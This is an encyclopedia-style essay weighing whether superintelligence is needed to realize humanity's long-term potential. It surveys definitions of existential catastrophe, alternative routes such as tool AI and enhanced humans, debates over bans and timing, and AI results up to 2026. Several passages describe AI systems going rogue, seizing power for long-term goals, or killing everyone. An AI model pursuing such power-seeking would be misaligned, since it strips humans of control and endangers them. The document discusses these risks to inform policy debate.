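# Whether superintelligence is necessary for realizing humanity's long-term potential

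## What does it mean to say that superintelligence is necessary?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms human experts at nearly every cognitive task where that is possible. Some philosophers and technologists hold that humanity would lose most of what its future could contain if it never built superintelligence. Others think that human science, weaker AI or enhanced human minds could achieve most of the same goals. These goals are usually defeating aging, manufacturing with molecular precision, settling other star systems, securing lasting safety from extinction, and making moral progress.

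Much of the dispute is factual, about how hard those goals are and how much human minds can achieve. But some of it is about what "potential," "superintelligence" and "necessary" mean. The literature uses each term in more than one sense, so two people who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers.

### Existential catastrophe and long-term potential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." The second category includes what he called a "crunch," in which human life goes on but never develops into a society of beings with much greater capacities and much longer lives. This could happen if a religious or ecological movement took over the world and used advanced surveillance to make its rule permanent.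 It could also happen if the technical difficulties of developing such a society proved too great, which Bostrom called technological arrest. He thought a crunch much less probable than sudden extinction, but said that a substantial slowdown in technology would be a reason to reconsider.

In a 2013 restatement, Bostrom replaced the crunch with a class he called permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Technological maturity means having nearly all the capabilities that physics allows a civilization to develop. In one form of stagnation, plateauing, progress flattens out somewhat above the present level but far below maturity.

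Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential," where that potential is the range of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants. Ord left the threshold vague, but most of the potential must be gone, with very little remaining. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his most relevant example, an "irrevocable relinquishment" of further technological progress. Ord compared this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's later life. Under his definition, a civilization that reached 60 percent of its potential without superintelligence would not have suffered an existential catastrophe, even though its loss would be enormous.

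What "potential" measures is less settled than these definitions suggest. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three readings. Potential might be the value of the best future still possible. She rejects this because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible: under a world dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of falling, the best future is still possible, and the takeover looks like a catastrophe all the same. Potential might instead be the value to expect if humanity acted as well as it could from now on, but that reading leaves out the scenarios that worry people precisely because humanity would act badly in them. Greaves prefers plain expected value, in which each possible future counts in proportion to its probability. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

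E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. She suggests 90 percent for α and allows that 50 would also be reasonable. The "if" refers to what C would bring about, so that merely learning of a catastrophe does not count as one.

Some invented numbers show how much the definition of potential matters. Let a future with well-behaved superintelligence be worth 100, a future in which superintelligence destroys humanity be worth nothing, and a future without superintelligence be worth 20. If potential is the best case, a permanent ban reduces it by four fifths, however dangerous the technology is. If potential is expected value, the effect of a ban depends on the danger. Suppose that superintelligence would certainly arrive without the ban and has an even chance of going well.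 The ban then lowers expected value from 50 to 20, a loss of 60 percent, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. If the chance of going well is only 15 percent, the ban raises expected value from 15 to 20. So a person can consistently believe that the best futures require superintelligence and that humanity should never build it.

If physics allows superintelligence, a technologically mature civilization, with nearly all the capabilities that physics allows, would presumably know how to build one. Superintelligence is then necessary for technological maturity more or less by definition, but this doesn't show whether it is needed to treat aging or reach other stars. The civilization could also leave the capability unused. It is more useful to test whether a civilization could have such goods without superhuman AI. Critics object to measuring potential by technology at all.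 *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk studies, argues that the standard definitions build in a contested vision in which a maximally technological future holds most of the value.

### What counts as superintelligence

In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch describes superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do in almost every field they care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses much the same definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, but excludes tasks like tic-tac-toe, at which nobody can be better than a competent human. He treats this as a minimum, so a system that barely meets it counts as superintelligent even if far more capable ones are possible.

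Both definitions leave open how the system comes to be better. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The simplest case is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation that runs at ten thousand times human speed and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The physical world would not speed up, so to the ten-thousand-fold mind a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to fall, and a laboratory experiment would seem to take ten thousand times as long.

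A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system," according to the EA Forum's glossary entry *Collective superintelligence*. Adding members or organizing them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. It can do things that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

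These differences affect which tasks each form suits. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. Bostrom calls what a form can do by itself its direct reach. He thought that each form could eventually produce the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

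All this makes it hard to say where superintelligence begins. A single AI system no cleverer than a good human researcher is plainly not a superintelligence. A million copies of it running around the clock at human speed would do about 2,700 years of work a day. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* estimates that the world's AI researchers together do nearly 200 years of work a day, its mathematicians just over 400, and its PhD students a bit more than 8,000. The million copies would therefore be like a very large research institute, but Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for something much more powerful than existing human groups, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out.

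If the same million copies ran a hundred times faster, they would do about 270,000 years of work a day, more than thirty times the doctoral students' total. They would then probably meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, provided the work divides up well and the copies coordinate, even though no single copy would have had a thought that a human could not have had. Someone who says that humanity can do without superintelligence, because millions of fast human-level systems would be enough, may therefore disagree with the other side only about the name. The disagreement is about more than the name if those who consider superintelligence necessary think the job needs minds of higher quality, or if those who consider it unnecessary would refuse the million fast copies too.

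### Four senses of "necessary"

In the strict sense, superintelligence is necessary for a goal if there is no other way to achieve it. For example, it would be necessary for building a molecular factory if the only workable design had so many interacting parts that no human-level mind, or organization of such minds, could ever find it. Strict necessity is very hard to establish because it rules out every alternative forever, and a single success by other means would refute it. It also has to be a claim about what minds like ours can do directly, since humans who can build a superintelligence can indirectly do whatever it does.

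In a more modest, practical sense, superintelligence is necessary if other routes exist but would probably take longer than civilization will last. For example, suppose human institutions could achieve lasting safety by learning to bring the risk of extinction close to zero, but would need 2,000 years, and the risk in the meantime is one in a thousand each year. Humanity would then have about a 14 percent chance of surviving long enough. The argument depends on how fast institutions learn and how high the annual risk is, and a modest change in either can overturn it. It must also account for any danger superintelligence itself would add.

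Sometimes people who call superintelligence necessary mean only that humanity would reach the same goals later without it. Suppose medicine would end aging in 2060 with superintelligence and in 2200 without it. The delay would mean death for almost everyone now alive, but it may make almost no difference to the range of futures open to humanity over millions of years. People often cite evidence of this necessity for speed, such as a faster drug search, to support the strict or practical claim, but it is much weaker evidence for those claims.

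Superintelligence could also be necessary in a constitutive sense, as part of the good itself rather than a means to it. Perhaps only a mind far greater than ours could have certain kinds of understanding or experience, and perhaps it is good that somebody has them. Humans could not then achieve this good by another method, because such a mind is part of what the good consists of. Ord's definition leaves room for this idea. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. But the constitutive argument requires minds that actually understand or experience something, and a merely capable system may not qualify. The minds may not need to be artificial, since sufficiently enhanced humans might qualify.

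### The four routes

Carlsmith lists several ways to get the main benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents. They include AI that does not act as an agent, AI with narrow or uneven abilities, AI that is fast but only somewhat better than humans, and enhanced humans. Together with ordinary human research, these alternatives fall into four routes.

| Route | What it permits | What it forbids |
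|---|---|---|
| Unaided human science | Researchers with ordinary brains, using instruments and conventional computing | AI that does part of the thinking; cognitive enhancement |
| Narrow AI | Systems that may be superhuman at one kind of task, such as chess or predicting the shapes of proteins | Any system that can do most other tasks as well |
| General AI short of superintelligence | Systems that do most intellectual work about as well as experts, or somewhat better | Systems far better than experts at nearly everything, including crowds of copies that jointly reach that level |
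| Enhanced humans | People with cognition raised by biological means or brain-computer interfaces, and brain emulations | Superhuman AI that does not originate in a human mind |

The routes can be combined, since enhanced scientists could use narrow AI. The common term "tool AI" spans several of the table's categories because it means AI that people keep under control by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability.

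It is also unclear where human enhancement ends and superintelligence begins. In 2002 Bostrom described an emulated person who gets smarter by running faster, adding computing resources or streamlining the emulation's architecture. Past some point the emulation might work out further improvements to itself, and each smarter version would be better at designing the next. One former human could end up with superhuman intelligence and corresponding power while everyone else's abilities stayed roughly the same. Carlsmith counts emulations as humans, so on his terms this would not be superintelligent AI. A civilization could therefore forgo superintelligence under this definition and still live with a mind that has the same powers and poses many of the same dangers.

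Carlsmith grants that the other routes may be slower or more expensive, so he requires only that they provide roughly the main benefits of superintelligence. He also notes that the gap may narrow when something other than thinking limits progress. If a treatment has to wait for clinical trials, or a technology for new factories, fast cognition slightly above the human level might do nearly as well as superintelligence.

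Giving up superintelligence is thus a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI. It would leave all four routes open, whereas giving up AI altogether would leave only unaided science and enhanced humans. So even if civilization would stagnate without AI, it might not stagnate without superintelligence.

### "Never" and "not yet"

Forgoing superintelligence means never building it, and Ord's example of relinquishment likewise depends on the choice being "irrevocable." A civilization that waits three centuries before building superintelligence loses something by the delay but keeps the option. On the largest scale, that loss may be small. *The Precipice* estimates that humanity loses about one part in five billion of its potential each year as galaxies recede beyond reach.

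The answer changes if only people now alive count. Bostrom observed that if "desirable" means desirable for them, then even a smooth arrival at an advanced future eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died first. The exception would be if there were a breakthrough in life extension or widespread use of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival. He did not try to settle whether only people now alive should count.

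Never building superintelligence would also be an odd sort of catastrophe, because it would not happen on any date. Greaves makes this point about space, where founding a first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth is an event but never founding one is not. One might therefore call the settlement an enormous gain without calling its absence a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. But an event that makes it far less likely that anyone will ever build superintelligence could count as a catastrophe. One example is the rise of a world government stable enough to enforce a ban forever.

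A treaty that every generation is free to reopen differs from a permanent ban, even if every generation renews it. Humanity could still realize its potential but never does. This is closer to what *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* describes, a civilization that survives but falls short of what it could have been. The paper rates such a future as nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe when measured against that potential. The loss may be as large as under a permanent ban, but people can still reverse the decision for as long as the civilization lasts.

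## Why would never building superintelligence count as a catastrophe?

Many of the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence also think that humanity has to build it someday. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said it would be tragic never to develop advanced AI, because "all the paths to really great futures" lead through machine superintelligence. He had begun to worry about a "permafrost," in which AI becomes so stigmatized that nobody ever develops it, although he thought this unlikely. In 2025 he told Adam Ford in an interview that never developing superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe.

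The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, takes a similar view. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (Mowshowitz, 2023) quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger as saying that the institute's leaders think never building artificial general intelligence (AGI) "would be the worst catastrophe in history" and would mean losing nearly all of the future's value. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Bensinger also calls never building superintelligence catastrophically bad.

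### The argument for necessity

The reasoning behind these statements has three premises:

1. Only a technologically mature civilization can have most of the value that humanity's future could contain.
2. Humans will not reach technological maturity with their own unaided minds.
3. Only superintelligence can supply the capabilities they lack.

If humanity never builds superintelligence, it therefore loses most of its potential. That loss meets Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe if it is permanent and large enough.

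"Technological maturity" here means capabilities other than building superintelligence itself, such as controlling aging, manufacturing with molecular precision and traveling between stars.

"Necessary" has different senses in the three premises. In premise 1, maturity is strictly necessary for most of the value. In premise 2, the necessity is practical, because ordinary humans could perhaps work everything out in a million years, but civilization would probably collapse or stall before then. In premise 3, the necessity is strict. A defender could weaken premise 3 to practical necessity and keep the conclusion, but weakening it to necessity for speed would make the argument fail.

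### How much of the value needs advanced technology?

Most support for Premise 1 comes from longtermists, who think the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Some of them argue that stagnation would lose value on the same scale as extinction. Suppose humanity never develops advanced AI because it is too afraid to, and lives on Earth at about today's standard of living for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills everyone. With a population of eight billion and lives of eighty years, that is ten trillion more lives. A civilization that settled a billion similar planets for the same length of time would have a billion times as many. Ten trillion lives are a negligible fraction of that, so stagnation would lose almost as many potential lives as extinction this century.

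This reasoning works only if value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives. If each further billion lives add less than the billion before, or if what matters most is that some civilization becomes just and wise, then 100,000 years on Earth might hold a large share of the possible value. No observation could settle which of these views is right. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) attacks the moral outlook that makes the cosmic totals look decisive, saying that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Someone who shares his objection can still accept premise 1, but needs another reason to think that a future in space would be many times better than a good one on Earth.

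The rest of premise 1 is an empirical question about how many places people or their descendants could reach and live in, and what technology that would take. Better surveys of nearby planets and tests of spacecraft propulsion would help answer it. Evidence that fairly modest technology is enough to settle other stars could weaken the premise, because a civilization far short of maturity could then have most of the value.

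Premise 1 also doesn't imply that a mature civilization would be a good one. Building superintelligence could lead to either of two other classes of existential catastrophe that Bostrom describes, both of which happen to civilizations that reach maturity. In "flawed realization," humanity reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed way, and in "subsequent ruination" it reaches maturity and then permanently ruins what it has (summarized in Goff 2025).

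### Could anything else supply the missing capabilities?

Longtermists who fear stagnation give three reasons for thinking that humanity needs advanced AI. First, some scientific projects might take people thousands of years, and AI could do the work far faster. Second, humans may not be able to predict and coordinate well enough to handle other existential risks, such as those from biotechnology, asteroids and ecological collapse. Third, somebody or something has to run the settlement of space, including self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from material they find. Even the nearest star is more than four light-years away. A probe that ran into trouble there would wait over eight years for an answer from Earth, so it would probably need to make its own decisions.

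These are reasons to think that a great future without advanced AI is unlikely, but people who give them usually admit that it is possible, so the reasons support practical necessity at most. The evidence that bears on premise 2 is therefore mostly about how quickly research productivity (the rate of technological progress divided by the effort spent on it) is falling, how many researchers there will be, and how likely civilization is to collapse in a given century. It also matters whether hard problems break down into pieces that a human mind can handle. If they usually do, a large enough organization could solve them, though slowly.

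A bigger gap between this case and premise 3 is that the AI these longtermists have in mind can be an agent that makes plans and understands its strategic situation, which is a much lower requirement than superintelligence. So even if all three of their reasons are sound, a civilization that stopped at general AI of roughly expert ability might still avoid stagnation. The argument is a good one against giving up advanced AI altogether, but using it against giving up superintelligence requires explaining why weaker systems wouldn't be enough.

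Premise 3 makes two claims, that superintelligence would supply the missing capabilities and that nothing else would. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 philosophy chapter, casts doubt on the first. It asks whether superintelligence could bring the benefits people expect of it, and finds too little reason to believe that a system able to solve humanity's major problems is close. But whether it is close matters mainly to people deciding what to sacrifice for it today, since a superintelligence that arrived in 300 years could still be necessary.

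The claim that only superintelligence could provide these goods is also empirical, and evidence could refute it for one good at a time. If narrow AI helped researchers find a treatment that stopped aging, that would show that defeating aging doesn't require superintelligence. Carlsmith's list of alternatives challenges the claim directly, as does the proposal in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* to build many other forms of AI while preventing superintelligence.

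Premise 3 looks strongest where success depends on being at least as capable as someone else. If humanity met a hostile alien civilization that had superintelligence, it would not help that human scientists could have matched the aliens' weapons after another 10,000 years of work.

How sure does a defender have to be that the alternatives will fail? Let a mature future be worth 100 and a stagnant one be worth 1, and let p be the chance that humanity reaches maturity without superintelligence. The expected value of forgoing superintelligence is then

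100p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 99p

If superintelligence would certainly go well, the future with it is worth 100. Forgoing it is then an existential catastrophe under Greaves's stricter threshold of 90 percent only if p is below about 9 percent. If superintelligence has an even chance of going well and otherwise destroys everything, the future with it is worth 50, and p has to be below about 4 percent. Greaves's looser threshold of 50 percent raises these limits to about 49 and 24 percent.

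These numbers are invented, but they show that it takes strong assumptions to call never building superintelligence a catastrophe. Someone who gives enhanced humans a one-in-three chance of reaching maturity can't call it one under the stricter threshold. Under the looser threshold, they can do so only if they think superintelligence has better than about a two-thirds chance of going well.

### Why people who agree about "never" disagree about "now"

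Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. They want governments to ban its development worldwide. Yet they say in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Enhanced humans might count as such minds, so this doesn't quite commit them to premise 3. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy, and see the choice as between rushing ahead and killing everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly.

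The argument for building superintelligence today because never building it would be a catastrophe depends on those being the only two options. Suppose a future with well-behaved superintelligence is worth 100, a future without it is worth 5, and building it today has a 10 percent chance of success and otherwise kills everyone. Building it today is then worth 10, twice as much as never building it. If those were the only options, someone who cared only about long-run value would have to accept a 90 percent chance of extinction. But suppose we could also wait fifty years, by which time the chance of success would have risen to 60 percent. Even with a one-in-five chance that civilization collapses in the meantime, waiting is worth 48. So the more someone thinks humanity would lose by never building superintelligence, the more their support for a ban depends on the ban ending someday.

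Yudkowsky and Soares admit that smarter-than-human AI could bring cures much sooner, so more people would die during a delay, unless the AI would have killed them anyway. In the meantime, they recommend gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrow AI for medical research, and preserving dead people's brains until medicine can revive them. Brain preservation fits a delay better than a permanent ban. They argue that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a person from a well-preserved brain, but if nobody ever builds such an AI, medicine would have to find another way to revive people.

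Mowshowitz agrees that never building AGI would be tragic, but thinks everyone dying would be far worse. If forced to choose between never building it and going ahead, he would accept a risk of extinction somewhat above 2 percent but far below 50 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the MIRI leaders' view that never building it would lose nearly all of the future's value, because extinction could then be only slightly worse in terms of long-run value. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse must either expect more from a future without AGI or give extra weight to people alive now.

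Bostrom wants to move faster, partly because other things could go wrong during a delay. He told Read that civilization was unlikely to stay on track for the thousand years that an overcautious public might want to wait. He also argued that the order of inventions matters. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, followed by molecular nanotechnology and then superintelligence, humanity has to survive three dangerous transitions. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can probably handle the other two.

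Suppose that humanity faces three transitions, each with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. It has a 73 percent chance of surviving all three, but a 90 percent chance if superintelligence comes first and removes the other two dangers. If hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 30 percent, the advantage disappears, because humanity then has at most a 70 percent chance. Bostrom acknowledged that people need time to prepare, so he and Yudkowsky could agree about the structure of the problem and still disagree about the numbers. It would help to have evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be today, how quickly safety research reduces that danger, and how large the other risks are.

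The disagreement has since sharpened. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) concludes that for people now alive, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls that kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

Another question is how a ban would end. Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, even though they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* similarly describes a hope that countries will prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop human intelligence augmentation, brain uploading or some other way out of danger. On this plan, the ban would end once human minds had been improved, and nobody can say when that will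 happen.

Proposed agreements differ in how clearly they leave room for eventually building superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes treaty language under which countries shall not develop superintelligence "by any means." It also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues much less fully for a treaty, or for adopting one immediately, than for the danger itself. The title of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) implies that there could be a right time to build it. Many Americans also seem to want a conditional ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

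Bostrom and Mowshowitz disagree about whether a conditional ban could become permanent. Bostrom fears that stigma, surveillance and censorship could lock in an orthodoxy against AI. Mowshowitz doubts that societies stay stuck like this for very long, and thinks it would be extremely hard to indefinitely keep every country from building AGI. He put the chance that nobody ever builds it at between 1 and 10 percent, assuming that AGI is not too difficult technically and that civilization survives at least a few more decades.

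## How much can AI short of superintelligence do?

A ban on superintelligence would still allow a great deal of AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks that AI would be enough to give people nearly everything they want.

### Tool AI

In his 2025 essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says that AI becomes uncontrollable when it combines autonomy, generality and capability. A system with only one of these properties is fairly harmless. For example, an auction bot bids by itself but can do nothing else, a small language model can discuss any topic but not very well, and AlphaGo plays Go extremely well but does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre would allow them under careful management but forbid systems with all three.

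This would still allow a brilliant general adviser that answers questions but takes no action, and general systems that work at about human level. Engineers could also combine many components into a system that is both general and highly capable, provided that no component comes close to AGI and that people can follow how the parts work together. If such a system acted on its own, its makers would have to state the probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines.

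Aguirre argues that forgoing AGI would sacrifice surprisingly little. He says better nuclear physics doesn't require an artificial nuclear physicist, because human physicists could do it with better tools. Narrow systems can also require far less computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much as the language model GPT-4. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would come later without AGI, and calls this "a real cost."

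Aguirre's examples are mostly things people want this century, such as medicine and better public debate. Someone who thinks that most of the future's value lies around other stars could grant him all of them and still believe that humanity had lost most of its potential. Aguirre answers that if only AGI could provide some enormous benefit, people can wait to build it until they know how to do so safely. His proposal is therefore a case for delay, and it doesn't commit him to the view that humanity could do without superintelligence forever.

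The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an earlier version of the idea, comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, rather than a single agent with its own goals. One of those jobs would be developing new services, so the collection could expand to cover nearly every task without any one system pursuing long-range plans in the world. Aguirre, who cites the model, concedes that modular systems might take more engineering than one huge neural network, but he thinks legal limits on computation would make them the practical choice as well as the safer one.

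Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wants something similar but calls it superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes domain-specific systems with firm limits on their autonomy, which would bring "almost all the benefits of AI" without the most extreme risks. He uses the phrase "domain-specific superintelligence" in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Business & Finance, 2026). By Bostrom's or Carlsmith's definition, a system that is superhuman in only one domain is narrow AI.

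Suleyman's best example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft medical system that solved 85 percent of the diagnostic case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors manage about 20 percent at most. Its job is narrow, but it works by coordinating general-purpose language models. His other examples are broader. One is a companion that helps anybody learn and get things done. Another is clean energy, in which he includes batteries, supply chains, carbon removal and fusion. A system that could help with all of that would probably know about much else too.

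Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability, though Suleyman acknowledges that less safe systems may be able to develop faster.

### Avoiding, handling and solving the alignment problem

Carlsmith has a more careful way of describing these options. He starts from two goals. One is safety, which means that AI systems don't "go rogue" on such a scale that they end up as the dominant actors on the planet. The other is access to the main benefits of superintelligence. The alignment problem, as he sees it, is that pursuing the benefits can cost humanity its safety. There are three ways not to fail:

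| | Does anyone build superintelligent agents? | Where the benefits could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | Other kinds of AI, or enhanced humans |
| Handling it | Yes, but people can safely use them only for limited tasks, such as mathematics | The agents for those tasks, and other minds for the rest |
| Solving it | Yes, and people can safely draw on their main abilities | The agents themselves |

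Carlsmith calls safety with the benefits "victory" and safety without them "costly non-failure." Solving the problem is always a victory, but avoiding or handling it could be either. So saying that superintelligence is necessary is roughly the same as saying that avoiding the problem can never be a victory. The two claims aren't identical, because building a superintelligence that wasn't an agent would still count as avoiding the problem.

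Victory in Carlsmith's sense requires that people have access to the benefits, but not that they use them. He would still say a society had won if it had the minds it needed to cure cancer but chose to use them for something else. This fits Ord's idea of potential as the range of good futures that remain open.

Carlsmith also suggests agents whose goals are only short-term, or are about something other than consequences. Much of the fear about AI concerns systems that would seize power now to achieve something years later. An agent whose only goal was to finish today's chemical analysis would have less reason to seize power. Carlsmith also mentions animals with enhanced cognition as a possibility in principle.

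He would accept a costly non-failure if necessary, but he doubts that it would be stable. Humanity is in that position today, without superintelligence or its benefits, and the danger remains. The benefits he cares about most would reduce that danger by helping people design safe successors, restrain reckless developers and decide wisely what to do next. He thinks weaker AI might help enough with these tasks to improve the situation radically, and calls such systems a key source of hope.

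### When thinking is not the bottleneck

A simple model shows how much the bottlenecks that Carlsmith mentions, such as clinical trials, could reduce the advantage of superintelligence. Suppose that a project needs C years of thought at human speed and W years of waiting for experiments or construction, and that AI does the thinking s times faster. The project then takes

C/s + W

years. If C and W are both ten, people without AI need twenty years. AI that thinks ten times faster cuts this to eleven years, and AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts it to just over ten. The step from fast AI to enormously fast AI saves less than a year. For a theorem, which needs no experiments, the same step would cut the time from a year to less than four days.

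In the model, both systems run the same experiments, but a much better mind might need fewer because it would guess better about what to try. If superintelligence cut the wait for experiments from ten years to three, it would finish in about three years, while the weaker system would still need eleven. In experimental science, then, the case for superintelligence depends much more on judgment, where current AI is weakest, than on speed.

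### What AI could do by late 2026

As of late 2026, no AI system is far better than experts at nearly everything, so nothing AI has achieved so far has required superintelligence.

AI short of superintelligence can already do a lot in mathematics. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions in computer science, simplifying and strengthening a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The first assumption was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. The second was that the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network must grow roughly as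 the cube of the number of points. The true exponents are at most 1.9992 and 2.9995, rather than 2 and 3.

Those improvements are tiny in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the work by less than 2 percent, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The result matters because theorists had built so much on the assumption that nobody could do better.

Linear programming is closer to everyday use. It is the mathematics of finding the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. In November OpenAI released an algorithm, produced by AI, that solves these problems efficiently, in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The researcher Sophie Huiberts had considered finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization.

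The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof. They released it as roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes an announcement expressing "full confidence" in it.

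According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion toward the end. This division of work is close to Aguirre's idea of an expert with an extremely powerful tool. But Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the proof still lacks a complete explanation that people can read. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet fully understand why.

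Most research is less tidy than proving a theorem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

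The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early progress look less impressive but gives little reason to discount the recent gains, since difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range.

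Results from real workplaces are lower. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over that period, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

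In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work undermines forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time with results from OpenAI's own work. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times the internal figure of about twelve minutes. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is an estimate derived from other benchmarks, and a few impossible assignments would lower the internal figure. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole of such a large gap. The gap also supports the view that today's systems are tools, since somebody has to notice when they fail.

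### Do proofs predict experiments?

Most of the goals that people usually name for superintelligence require experiments, but there is good reason to expect AI to be better at proofs. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. A proof checker or a software test can check an attempt in seconds. At one result per second, a model gets more than 30 million results a year. A laboratory that needs a month for each experiment can provide twelve results a year, or a few thousand if it runs hundreds of experiments at once, and some of those results will be wrong because biological measurements are noisy.

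The data fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

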